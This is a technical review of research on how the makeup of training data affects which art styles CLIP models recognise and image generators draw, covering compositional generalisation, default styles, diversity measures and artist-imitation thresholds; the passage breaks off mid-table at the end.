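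### Why the doodles failed

The clearest failure was on Quickdraw, where the model trained on the broadest mixture recognised 50.7% of doodles when that mixture included doodles of the same objects, but only 1.7% when it did not. The model had learned to recognise doodles of particular objects without learning anything general about how doodles represent objects.

One possible cause was that about half of DomainNet's training captions named the style, which might have led CLIP to represent doodles separately from other styles. When Kempf and colleagues used only general words such as "picture", the vectors for doodles moved closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on new objects was just 0.7%. They then identified the neurons that mattered most for recognising each object in each style. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons with the other styles than those styles shared with one another.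 The network seems to have learned a partly separate way of processing doodles, so learning to recognise lions in photographs did little to help it recognise them in doodles.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) give a mathematical account of the alternative in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* Suppose that a network represents a picture by adding one vector for its style and another for its object. Then

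sketched lion = photographed lion + sketched dog − photographed dog

and a network that has seen the three pictures on the right can work out the one on the left. Uselis and colleagues prove that, with this structure, a model needs to see each style and each object in only two combinations to handle all the others.

Networks do not always learn this structure. In experiments with simple images, such as coloured shapes, Uselis and colleagues found that it emerged only when the training set had many different combinations. More images of the same combinations did not help. Large pretrained models, including CLIP, had this structure only partially. These were also recognition experiments, but *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that image generators benefit similarly from more combinations.

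### From recognising drawings to making them

The tests above measure only whether CLIP identifies the object in a picture correctly. To pass them, a model has to recognize the dog in a woodcut despite the black lines, but it doesn't have to be able to tell a woodcut from an engraving. A generator has to reproduce those lines, so good recognition does not imply that a generator trained on the same pictures would draw well.

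There is some evidence that the two abilities depend on training data in similar ways. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in training sets and compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. In both kinds of model, performance followed roughly

performance = a + b × log(number of examples)

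so going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 helped about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. If styles follow the same rule, the first examples of a rare style are worth far more than additional examples of a common one. But the concepts were mostly objects, and the main scores for the generators were for attractiveness and for matching the prompt. Neither shows whether a generator got a style right.

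Researchers can also use an image generator as a recogniser. A program adds noise to a picture, has the network estimate that noise once with each candidate caption, and picks the caption that gives the smallest error. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested this method with three versions of Stable Diffusion. The models were good at matching captions to pictures they had generated themselves, and tended to be better at recognising the kinds of content they were better at generating. They did worse on pictures from other versions. This was especially true of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, whose own pictures have a consistent glossy look with the subject in the centre.

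This suggests that recognition and generation go together only for the kinds of picture that a model normally makes. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was the best generator of the three but did worse than the earlier versions on the ordinary benchmarks (39% against 43%). Jeong and colleagues recovered much of the loss by changing how much each noise level counted, using 5% of the test data to choose the weights, so the network must have contained useful information about those pictures that the standard method missed. Their tests covered objects, colours, positions and counting, so it is unclear whether the same is true of art styles.

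Image generators may also fail on quickdraw. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) used them to produce extra training pictures in DomainNet's styles. The extra pictures helped recognition models with several styles but did little for quickdraw. The paper's guess is that the generators could not draw anything that simple. If so, very sparse drawings may be difficult for both CLIP models and image generators because they have so little in common with photographs.

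CLIP can also affect a generator directly, as its text encoder. Stable Diffusion 2 replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, which was trained on different data. Willison (2022) noted that adding the name of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski to a prompt, a popular way to get a polished picture, no longer worked. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said the company had not filtered out artists and attributed the loss of their styles to the way the new model encoded its data (Fortune, 2022). If he was right, a generator can stop responding to the name of a style even though pictures in that style are still in its training set.

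The best mixing ratio for CLIP is the result that applies least well to image generators. Adding drawings to CLIP's training data does little harm, because recognising more sketches hardly affects how it recognises photographs. In a generator, the mixture also influences the default style, as in the example of the thousand dogs. With equal numbers of photographs and drawings, about half of the people who asked for a dog without naming a style could get a drawing.

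## Tests of variety against quantity in diffusion models

Replacing photographs with drawings in CLIP's training data changed what it could recognise, even with the same number of images. The closest equivalent test for image generators used coloured shapes. A generator that had seen many different pairings of colour and shape could draw new pairings, and extra pictures of the same pairings did not help. Tests on larger generators suggest that their default look follows the training images fairly closely. But other things can also narrow that look, so a finished model that keeps producing it hasn't necessarily learned from a narrow collection.

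### Coloured shapes

For *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, researchers at Princeton University trained small diffusion models from scratch on simple computer-drawn pictures. The main test used four shapes and eight colours, which make 32 combinations. The researchers trained models on 8, 16 or 24 of these and then asked them to draw the rest. Every colour and shape appeared in training, so the models only had to combine familiar ones in new ways. A picture counted as correct only if both its colour and shape were right.

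The total number of training images stayed fixed at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000, so more combinations meant fewer images of each. With 15,000 images, 8 combinations got 1,875 each and 24 got 625.

Models trained on 15,000 images drew 38.4% of the new combinations correctly when their training data included 8 combinations, 89.6% with 16, and 100% with 24. Using more images with the same number of combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. Models trained on 24 combinations drew all the others correctly even with only 10,000 images.

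The researchers repeated the 15,000-image test with more shapes and colours. These are the results for set-ups in which each shape appeared in fewer than six colours on average:

| Shapes | Colours | Combinations in training | Colours per shape | New combinations drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 38.4% |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 42.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 59.1% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 89.6% |
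| 8 | 8 | 32 | 4 | 100% |
| 8 | 16 | 32 | 4 | 100% |

In the other six set-ups, each shape appeared in at least six colours, and accuracy was always 100%. Twelve set-ups are too few to tell whether the number of colours per shape matters more than the total number of combinations.

The low scores are imprecise, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The 38.4% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 38.4 points. In a related test, models that trained on 11 of the 32 combinations, with only about 3,400 images, got the shape right 93% of the time and the colour 94%.

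Accuracy also improved for most other pairs of attributes when training included more combinations. For position and shape, accuracy on shape rose from 13% to 100% as the share of combinations in training went from about a quarter to three-quarters. The total number of images also grew in these tests, so they are weaker evidence that variety itself helps. Accuracy did not improve at all for one pair, shape and number of objects. In most of the failures for that pair, the objects touched and merged into a blob.

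Models trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw slightly larger ones, up to about 24 pixels, but failed from 27 upwards. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images, with the same range of sizes, made no clear difference to this limit.

### What would have to hold for styles

The result for colour and shape would extend to artistic style and subject only if a style worked in much the same way on every subject. Red looks the same on a circle and a square, but a woodcut needs different lines for fur, water and a face. A model trained on woodcuts of ships may therefore still be unable to draw a dog as a woodcut.

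Size and shape give some idea of what happens when attributes interact, since the same radius setting produces a different outline for a circle and a triangle. Even with three-quarters of the combinations in training, models drew the right size in only 72% of new combinations. Styles that mostly change colour, such as sepia, should therefore transfer to new subjects more easily than styles that redraw the subject, such as Cubism.

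The extra pictures would also have to be close to repeats. In the experiment, the pictures of a red circle differed only slightly in colour and by some noise, so the model could learn very little from the thousandth. A thousand watercolours of rivers differ in brushwork, light and composition, so a model could learn a good deal about watercolour from them, even if it still had trouble with a watercolour of a laptop.

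Finally, the model would need labels that identify each picture's style. The Princeton models received exact labels, but captions in real collections often leave out the medium. When the researchers replaced the numerical size labels with sentences encoded by CLIP's text encoder, accuracy on sizes between the trained ones fell from 97% to 13%. This was a single run, and size is a quantity, so style words may work better. Still, the result shows that the text encoder can prevent a model from drawing what its training images would otherwise allow.

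If these conditions hold even roughly, the result supports the same advice as the CLIP experiments, to collect examples of a style that show many different subjects. It is not evidence about styles missing from the training data, because every colour and shape in the test had appeared in training. Six subjects per style are also unlikely to be enough, even though six colours per shape were. Repeating the experiment with real styles in place of colours would give a better estimate of how many subjects a style needs.

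### What a model draws unasked, and what it can draw

*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) separately measures whether a model varies its pictures when the prompt leaves something open and whether it can draw a particular variation on request. It covers 30 everyday things, such as tables, dogs and birds, and 494 attributes, such as materials, breeds and colours. "A table in a living room" is an open prompt, while "a glass table in a living room" asks for one attribute.

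A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then estimates the probability that each generated picture shows a glass table, a wooden table and so on. If s(a) is the average probability for attribute a, its score is

S(a) = s(a) − average of s over the other attributes of the same type

As an invented example, suppose the open prompt gives averages of 0.8 for wood, 0.2 for metal and 0.2 for glass. Wood scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and metal and glass each score 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The Does-It Metric is 1 minus the average of these scores, ignoring their signs, which gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfectly balanced model.

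The Can-It Metric uses the prompts that name an attribute. If the prompt for a glass table gives averages of 0.7 for glass, 0.3 for wood and 0.1 for metal, glass scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. This model can draw a glass table, even though its default is narrow.

The real models behaved similarly. Without further instructions, all four drew mostly wooden tables, passenger planes and perched birds, but they could often draw glass tables, military planes and flying birds on request. Models also sometimes failed to draw on request what they drew unprompted. One recent model, for example, drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but struggled when the prompt asked for them. This is another reason not to treat a failed request as proof that a style is missing.

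Larger models tended to have narrower defaults. The Does-It score fell from 0.815 for the smallest model to 0.785 for the largest, FLUX.1-dev. But guidance, the setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely, had a bigger effect. Raising it from 2 to 7.5 in one model lowered the Does-It score from 0.839 to 0.802, while the Can-It score rose from 0.261 to 0.315. The training images were the same, so guidance can narrow a default by itself.

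To find out how much the training images matter, Teotia and colleagues used a version of one model trained only on CC12M, the collection of captioned web images. They scored the collection's pictures of tables, birds and so on in the same way as the generated ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85. Ceramic bowls, for example, scored high in both sets, and wooden bowls low.

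This is fairly good evidence that defaults follow the training images, at least for attributes like these. It doesn't show that the model copies the proportions exactly, because the correlation would still be perfect if a model doubled every imbalance in its training set. So the result is compatible with the kind of exaggeration in the example of the thousand dogs. The same vision-language model also scored both sets, so any consistent mistakes it made would raise the correlation.

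Flying birds were one exception. They were fairly common in the training images, but the model rarely drew them unasked, so adding more pictures of them might not be enough to make the model draw them by default. None of these attributes is a medium such as watercolour or woodcut, so it is unclear whether default styles follow the training images as closely.

### When the training set shrinks

A model can match the most common attributes and still lose much of the variety in its training images. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different pictures a set contains. The calculation compares every pair of pictures and puts the similarities in a table, with 1 for identical pictures. After division by the number of pictures, this table has eigenvalues λ that add up to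 one, and

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

A set of identical pictures scores 1, and a set of n completely different pictures scores n. In the example of the thousand dogs, suppose pictures in the same medium count as identical and pictures in different media as completely different. The eigenvalues are then the shares of the three media, 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the score is 1.43. Replacing the woodcuts, the rarest medium, with photographs would lower the score only slightly, to 1.35.

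Larger sets tend to score higher, so Farnia and colleagues compared sets of equal size. The real ImageNet pictures scored 2,534, while pictures from six generators scored between 1,655 and 2,280. For photographs of faces, the real set scored 513 and the best generator's set scored 344.

The researchers then trained two kinds of generator on smaller parts of the same collections:

| Generator | Training images | Score of generated pictures | Score of real pictures |
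|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, on ImageNet | Full set | 2,203 | 2,534 |
| | Half | 1,432 | 2,534 |
| | One tenth | 255 | 2,534 |
| Latent diffusion, on faces | Full set | 295 | 514 |
| | Half | 261 | 514 |
| | One quarter | 170 | 514 |

This result mostly shows the effect of training on fewer pictures, rather than on less varied ones. The score is calculated on at most 20,000 pictures because larger sets take too long. If the researchers chose the smaller sets at random, 20,000 pictures from a tenth of ImageNet are on average as varied as 20,000 from the whole. A model that copied its training images would have scored close to 2,534, whereas StyleGAN-XL scored 255. The smaller set still had most of the full set's variety, but the network failed to reproduce it.

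The size of the loss also depends on the measure. Coverage, the share of real pictures that have a similar generated one, fell only from 0.96 to 0.93 when StyleGAN-XL was trained on a tenth of ImageNet. Another measure, recall, fell from 0.74 to 0.42.

Farnia and colleagues suggest that some variety goes missing before training starts, because any sample tends to be less varied than the world it comes from. For n pictures in r categories, the logarithm of the effective number of categories is too low by about

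(r − 1) / 2n

With 1,000 equally common styles and 10,000 pictures, this is 0.05, and the collection appears to have about 951 styles. With 100,000 pictures, it appears to have 995. The researchers prove that the logarithm of the Vendi score also rises, on average, with sample size. This effect can't explain StyleGAN-XL's low score, because a perfect copy of the smaller training set would have the same shortfall and still score far higher.

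Changing how a model generates pictures can recover some of the variety. Farnia and colleagues took an already trained diffusion model and steered each new picture away from those it had already made. Its variety score rose from 604 to 751, compared with 1,748 for real pictures, and its pictures also became more realistic by the usual measures. The training images had not changed, so the model had learned more variety than it normally showed.

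All these sets contained photographs, and random subsets keep roughly the same mix of subjects. A test of style coverage would need to replace whole styles with more pictures in the remaining ones, so that the total stayed the same, as it did with the coloured shapes.

### Loops that end in lighthouses

Researchers who study finished models usually can't change the training images, so they look for patterns in the output. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, then LLaVA, a model that describes images, described the picture in up to 50 words, and that description became the next prompt.

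Hintze and colleagues ran 100 deliberately varied prompts at seven levels of randomness, making 700 loops of 100 rounds each. One loop began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room. The team calls the results "visual elevator music". The final descriptions fell into about 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night.

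The number 12 is approximate. It comes from a method that sorts descriptions into groups and stops adding groups when they no longer improve the fit much. When the researchers analysed each level of randomness separately, they got between 14 and 20 groups. The groups are mostly subjects, so they are better evidence of narrow content than of narrow style. Hintze and colleagues do think the pictures share the look of stock photography.

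A loop can turn a weak tendency into a strong one. Suppose that a woodcut has a 10% chance of turning into a photograph in each round, perhaps because the description leaves out the medium, and that a photograph has a 0.1% chance of turning into a woodcut. Few loops that begin with a woodcut would still show one after 100 rounds, and in the long run the share of woodcuts would settle at

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%

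A single request for a woodcut might still work very well, so where a loop ends up is a poor guide to what the generator can draw.

According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze thinks the convergence comes largely from "a bias in the dataset", because the training images show what people like to photograph. This is plausible, since people take many photographs of lighthouses and cathedrals. But the experiment did not vary any training set, and the published paper leaves that to future work.

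The descriptions are another possible cause. LLaVA had instructions to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which could easily lead it to mention a storm that isn't in a picture of a lighthouse. The 50-word limit also forces LLaVA to leave out details, and the generator then fills the gaps with its defaults.

When Hintze and colleagues combined four generators with four describing models, the choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed from round to round, while the choice of generator explained 0.2%. This suggests the describing model matters a lot, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the generators' training data. The four generators probably learned from similar web images, in which case swapping one for another would hardly change the training data.

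### Default styles across versions of Stable Diffusion

*Quantifying Stylistic Convergence in Stable Diffusion Models*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, compares four versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2.1, XL and 3.5) using five sets of prompts and three measures of visual similarity. The early versions had only a weak default style. It was more pronounced in the newer versions, especially when the prompt gave little direction, and was particularly strong in XL.

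The developers changed the networks and text encoders between these versions, as well as the training images, and tuning on people's preferences could have further narrowed the later models' range of styles. Any of these could strengthen a default style, and comparing finished versions can't separate their effects. Two of the three similarity measures, CLIP and DINO, also respond to a picture's content, so some of the apparent similarity in style may be similarity in content.

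The thesis also examined pictures that users had made and shared. In contrast to the earlier result, those from models based on Stable Diffusion XL were more varied in style than those from models based on version 1.5. Users can write more specific prompts or train the model further on new styles, so a model with a strong default style can still produce varied pictures. The shared pictures don't show whether Stable Diffusion XL could already draw these styles, because further training may have added them.

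Users can also make a collection of pictures less varied. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) covers more than six million prompts from CivitAI, a website where people share models and pictures. Repeated prompts made up 40–50% of submissions, and the language became more uniform as people adopted popular tags. If thousands of people ask for the same kind of picture, their results will look alike even if the model has no strong default style.

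Prompts that leave the style open avoid some of this problem. In the pilot study *Spot the Pipeline*, Disley (2026) asked 15 experienced users to identify which of five image tools had made each picture from such prompts. Some tools were easier to recognise than others, which suggests that some have a distinctive default look, but the study was small and does not indicate where the look comes from.

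To show that training data causes a default style, researchers would need to train two generators on different images, keep everything else the same, and give both the same open prompts at the same guidance setting. The model trained only on CC12M is a good starting point because its training images are known. Researchers could train a second copy after replacing some of the photographs with woodcuts, then check whether its default style changed.

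## How many of an artist's images a model needs

Pictures of many different subjects help a generator learn a style, but it also needs enough of them. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the imitation threshold, the number of an artist's images in the training set beyond which a model recognisably imitates the artist when the prompt names them. For four models from 2022, the thresholds lie between about 200 and 420 images.

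A few hundred images is a tiny number in a collection of billions, and it is probably about right for those models. The exact figures are much less certain, and there may be no sharp threshold. Differences in how often training shows each picture explain most of the apparent conflict with the adapters that learned an artist's style from 9 to 50 pictures.

### Counting, generating and scoring

Verma and colleagues used two lists of 400 artists, one classical and one modern, and treated each artist as a single style. They did the same for faces, with 400 celebrities and 400 politicians.

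The researchers first counted each artist's images. They searched the training captions for the artist's name and looked at up to 100,000 of the matching images, about a quarter of which were no longer online. A caption that mentions Van Gogh may belong to a photograph of a museum café, so they discarded images that CLIP did not match with "an artwork". They then used CSD, the style measure, to discard works that looked too unlike reference pictures by the artist. Across artists and faces, only about 60% of the images with a name in the caption showed that person or that artist's work.

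The model then generated 1,000 images per artist, 200 from each of five prompts such as "A painting in the style of X" and "A sketch in the style of X". Each artist's score is the average CSD similarity between these images and the ten training images most like them.

Finally, they sorted the artists from fewest images to most and looked for the point where the scores jump. A standard program for this divides the sorted scores into segments and looks for the division with the smallest value of

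Σ (score − average score of its segment)² + β × number of dividing points

where β is a penalty that keeps the program from dividing the list at every small bump. The threshold is the image count at the first dividing point.

The paper illustrates the idea with four artists. The training set has 57 images by the American abstract painter Robert Goodnough, 127 by the Korean painter Park Seo-Bo, about 11,000 by Piet Mondrian and about 213,000 by Van Gogh. The model imitates Mondrian and Van Gogh well but the other two badly. These examples are consistent with any threshold between 127 and about 11,000 images, so the estimate depends on the full lists.

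### The thresholds and their uncertainty

| Model | Training set | Classical artists | Modern artists | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | LAION-400M (400 million images) | 416 | 412 | 626 | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION-2B-en (2.3 billion) | 304 | 208 | 399 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-2B-en (2.3 billion) | 302 | 212 | 371 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B (5.85 billion) | 330 | 292 | 617 | 385 |

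Verma and colleagues repeated the calculation on 1,000 random subsets of each list to see how much the thresholds depend on which artists are included. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, they report thresholds of 304 ± 56 images for the classical artists and 208 ± 26 for the modern ones. Elsewhere, the paper gives the errors as ± 2 and ± 1, which appear to be the larger errors divided by the square root of 1,000. Errors calculated that way shrink as the number of repetitions grows, so the larger ones better reflect the effect of the choice of artists.

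Even those may be too small. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, put the classical threshold for the same model at 112. The later version added averaging over subsets, which may explain part of the change, but the gap between 112 and 304 is 192, more than three times 56. The modern threshold changed little, from 198 to 208.

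An art expert rated generated images for 20 artists, half of them above the threshold and half below, and agreed with the threshold in 95% of cases. This is decent evidence that models imitate common artists better than rare ones, but it is little help in locating the threshold. Both versions of the paper report the same 95%, although the thresholds changed in between, so the rating doesn't settle which figure is better.

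The number of pictures in a style seems to matter much more than their share of the collection, as the example of the thousand dogs suggested. The classical thresholds in the table range only from 302 to 416 pictures, even though the corresponding shares range from about one image in a million for LAION-400M to one in 18 million for LAION-5B. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just three training sets and the models differ in other ways.

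Stable Diffusion 2.1 needed more images than the 1.x versions on all four lists, despite its larger training set. Verma and colleagues think the new text encoder is responsible. The 1.x versions share an encoder and have nearly identical thresholds for politicians, which is consistent with this explanation. But the training set changed along with the encoder, so either could be the cause.

### What equal counts leave out

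Verma and colleagues looked for Van Gogh's threshold by comparing different artists within one model. They used how well the model imitates Goodnough, who has 57 images in the training data, to estimate how well it would imitate Van Gogh if it had trained on only 57 of his. Training many copies of a model, each with a different number of Van Goghs, would be more direct, but they estimate it would cost about $10 million.

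This works only if artists with the same count would get about the same score. Verma and colleagues tested this by pairing artists whose counts differ by less than 10 and averaging the differences in their scores. The averages were −0.009 for classical artists and −0.001 for modern ones, which they take as confirmation. But positive and negative differences cancel out. If one artist scored 0.3 higher than a neighbour and another scored 0.3 lower, the average would be zero even though the assumption was badly wrong. Averaging the absolute differences would be a better test. Many of the pairs also probably consist of artists with almost no images, because the counts cluster at the bottom of the list, and nearly all of those artists score low anyway.

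There are good reasons to expect equal counts to give unequal results:

- **Distinctiveness.** CSD could not tell the Japanese printmakers Utamaro and Yoshitoshi apart. A model that has learned Japanese prints in general could therefore get a good score for either of them without having learned the name. Nothing similar would help an artist whose work looks like nobody else's.
- **Captions.** The celebrity Cacee Cobb has 706 images in the training set, well above the threshold, but the model imitates her badly. She is alone in only six of them. Names also vary. Gustav Adolf Mossa has 19 images under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa", which Verma and colleagues give as the reason for his unexpectedly high score.
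- **Copies.** The count includes every copy of a picture. Van Gogh made roughly 2,000 paintings and drawings, so 213,000 images come to about 100 per work, and surely far more for the famous ones. Three hundred different paintings and 300 copies of one poster count the same.

Famous artists' works probably also have more accurate captions and more copies online, so a high image count comes with other advantages. Verma and colleagues mention image variety and how well captions match images as factors to study in later work.

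The method also assumes that each image contributes equally. To test this, the researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 400 images of a politician and repeated this 20 times with different random selections. For the five politicians they tested, the scores varied by 0.02 or 0.03 around averages of 0.30 to 0.38. However, random sets of 400 will tend to have a similar mix of good and bad images, so this doesn't show that any two images are equally useful. The researchers also explain the lower threshold for politicians by saying that politicians have about twice as many pictures in which they appear alone, and that such pictures make a face easier to learn. This suggests that some images contribute more than others.

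### A jump or a slope

Verma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled the number of images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on between 50 and 800 pictures of each of ten politicians who became well known after the original training data was collected. They mixed these pictures with random LAION images to make 10,000 in total, and trained on the set once.

| Pictures of the politician | 50 | 100 | 200 | 250 | 400 | 800 |
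|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The average score for politicians above the original threshold was 0.26, so Verma and colleagues read off 250 as the number of images needed. They had estimated 234 without any tuning, and they conclude that the method is accurate. But the 234 comes from the older calculation, and the newer one gives 284 and 302 for two closely related models.

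A bigger problem is that the scores don't jump at 250. Each doubling of the number of pictures, from 50 up to 800, adds between 0.05 and 0.09 to the score. This is close to the logarithmic rule that Udandarao and colleagues found for concepts in general. The threshold would have been 200 pictures with a pass mark of 0.21, and 400 with a pass mark of 0.29.

The program that finds the thresholds can report a dividing point even when scores rise steadily, because two flat steps fit a slope better than one flat line. Verma and colleagues do see a large jump in their graphs for artists, and styles may behave differently from faces. But scores rise gradually in the experiment, which is the only part of the study that changes the number of pictures while keeping the person the same. Developers therefore have little reason to expect a style with 290 pictures to fail and one with 310 to work.

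### Which artists Stable Diffusion imitated well

Somepalli and colleagues compared how well Stable Diffusion 2.1 imitated 96 artists, though they did not count training images. Leonid Afremov, who painted bright city scenes with a palette knife, and the pointillist Georges Seurat were among the artists it imitated best. The fantasy illustrators Greg Rutkowski and Ruan Jia were among those it imitated worst, and the results bore little resemblance to their work. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Midjourney could imitate both illustrators.

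Somepalli and colleagues cite a report that the developers had excluded Rutkowski's work from the training data, and they suspect the same for five other artists. The founder of Stability AI instead blamed the way the new model encodes text. The higher thresholds for Stable Diffusion 2.1 fit his explanation at least as well, since a model probably needs more examples to learn a name that its text encoder represents poorly. A low score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

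How well a model imitates an artist also depends heavily on the subject of the picture. Somepalli and colleagues generated 4,000 images from prompts that gave only an artist's name and searched a large set of LAION images for the closest match in style. The match's caption named the right artist 24.5% of the time. This fell to 10.8% when the prompts also asked for a woman, a subject many of the artists painted. It was 6.4% for a house and 4.9% for a dog, which few of them painted. Captions often omit the artist, so all of these figures are too low, but they can still be compared with each other.

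Somepalli and colleagues also measured how much an artist's score fell when the prompt asked for a dog. The fall tended to be larger for artists whose works closely resemble one another, such as Fra Angelico with his religious scenes, and smaller for Picasso. The correlation was 0.568, so resemblance accounts for about a third of the variation. They conclude that the styles of artists who painted many subjects transfer better to new subjects. That is plausible, but they measured resemblance with CSD, so an artist who often changed style could also look varied.

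A large number of images doesn't prevent this kind of entanglement. In the count for Stable Diffusion 1.1, Gustav Klimt has 33,872 images, over 100 times the threshold. Yet when Somepalli and colleagues asked version 2.1 for a painting in his style, they got a version of *The Kiss* every time. For Andy Warhol, they always got his *Marilyn Diptych*. When they asked for a woman in the style of Thomas Kinkade, the model sometimes drew one of his cottages instead. They attribute the link between some names and particular images to memorisation, which would be expected if a few famous works make up much of an artist's count.

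### Artists' names in newer models

All the thresholds come from 2022 models, and artists' names often work less well in later ones. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Adobe tried Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX for *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, but left both out of their dataset because the names often had little or no effect, even in simple prompts. They suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data, and that describing the style might still work. If it does, the models can still produce the style, but not from the artist's name alone.

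They measured the effect of names in some slightly older models by generating each picture with and without the artist's name and comparing the two with CLIP. A similarity of 1 would mean that the name changed nothing:

| Model | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.63 | 0.82 |

Artists' names had the least effect in PixArt-Σ. In every model, they had less effect in long prompts than in short ones. The thresholds are based only on very short prompts, so an artist just above the threshold might have almost no visible influence on images made from the longer prompts that many users write.

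*Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art* (2025) reports a similar decline for Van Gogh, one of the best-represented artists. In most cases, Stable Diffusion imitated him better than the newer models FLUX and F-Lite did.

Van Gogh's name still has a strong effect in some newer models. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Starry Night*, gave FLUX, Qwen, LongCat and Hunyuan 1,000 prompts that combined an ordinary scene with his name. Three volunteers checked each image. About 55% of the images had the swirling sky of *The Starry Night*, and about 52% had a strong blue and yellow palette whatever the scene. Cypresses appeared in 17%. Of the images prompted with the name of the Chinese painter Qi Baishi, 45% had a generic ink-painting background of mountains, pines or mist, and 23% had unrequested calligraphy.

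These percentages pool all four models, so FLUX may respond to the names much less than the other models do. Van Gogh is also one of the most famous painters, and the names that failed in the earlier test may have been mostly less famous.

The audit also exposes a weakness in the threshold study. Verma and colleagues deliberately compare the generated images with only the ten most similar training images, so that a model gets credit for capturing one aspect of an artist's work or a person's face even if it misses others. A model that answered every request for Van Gogh with *The Starry Night* could therefore get an excellent score. The threshold marks the point where a model can produce something recognisable, which may be a single famous picture. Drawing a subway platform as Van Gogh might have painted it is much harder, and probably takes a wider range of his pictures rather than more copies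 of the same ones.

The thresholds for newer models are unknown. The developers of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have not published their training images, so outsiders can't count how many came from each artist.

### Why an adapter needs fewer pictures

An artist at the classical threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1 accounts for about one in 7.6 million training images. If each training step uses 2,000 images, one of the artist's pictures appears about once every 3,800 steps. Between appearances, training adjusts the same weights for millions of other pictures. Some of the artist's images also have captions that omit the artist's name, and many images whose captions include the name show something else.

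When someone trains an adapter, every step uses the artist's pictures. A person has picked them for their similar style, and every caption contains the word meant to trigger that style. The network can already draw, so the adapter only has to learn what is particular to this artist.

Repetition is probably the most important difference between the experiment with politicians and training an adapter. In the experiment, the politicians' pictures made up as much as 8% of the training images, hundreds of thousands of times the usual share in pretraining, yet the number needed was still about 250. The experiment showed each picture only once. If an adapter trains on 20 pictures and goes through them 50 times (an invented but ordinary case), the style is shown 1,000 times. Repeating a picture is less useful than showing a new one, but it is evidently enough for the adapter to learn the style. The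 comparison is rough, because a face may need more examples than a style, and the experiment adjusted the existing network rather than adding an adapter.

The two kinds of study also use different standards for success. Verma and colleagues looked for a jump in similarity to the closest training images. Ren and colleagues mostly asked people which of two imitations they preferred, and people can prefer a poor imitation if the other is worse.

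Verma and colleagues distinguish their question from that of DreamBooth, a method for tuning a model on a handful of pictures. Their threshold is a rough estimate of how many examples of an artist's work the pretraining data must include for the artist's name to work without further tuning, and it doesn't limit what a user can add afterwards. Goodnough's 57 images are too few by every estimate in the table, but if most of them show different paintings, they are more than Ren and colleagues used for any of their 17 artists.

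## The aesthetic filter behind Stable Diffusion's training data

Developers usually discard a large part of the images they collect, and what they discard affects which styles a model can learn. Stable Diffusion's developers filtered the images for its early versions partly with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model that estimates how much people would like a picture. It gives high scores to attractive, recognisable scenes and low scores to abstract paintings and photographs of museum objects. But the developers used a fairly low cut-off. The filter reduced the amount of some kinds of art, but art as a whole probably made up a larger share of the images after filtering than before.

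### How the predictor scores an image

The predictor comes from LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the image collections of the same name. Its founder describes the method in *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022). The training data are pictures that people had rated from 1 to 10 according to how much they liked them. CLIP turns each picture into a vector v, and the predictor computes

score = w · v + b

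Training adjusts the list of weights w and the number b until the scores are close to the ratings. Schuhmann also tried more complicated formulas. Some had slightly smaller errors, but he preferred how this one ranked LAION's images.

A formula this simple can't apply a separate standard to each style. Suppose that CLIP represents a picture by adding one vector for its style and another for its subject, the structure that Uselis and colleagues describe. The score is then

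w · style + w · subject + b

and an abstract style changes every picture's score by the same amount, whether the picture is a good example of the style or a bad one. CLIP has this structure only in part, so the real scores are less rigid.

Schuhmann scored the 2.37 billion LAION images with English captions and released subsets at several cut-offs, including these:

| Lowest score allowed | Images | Share of the collection |
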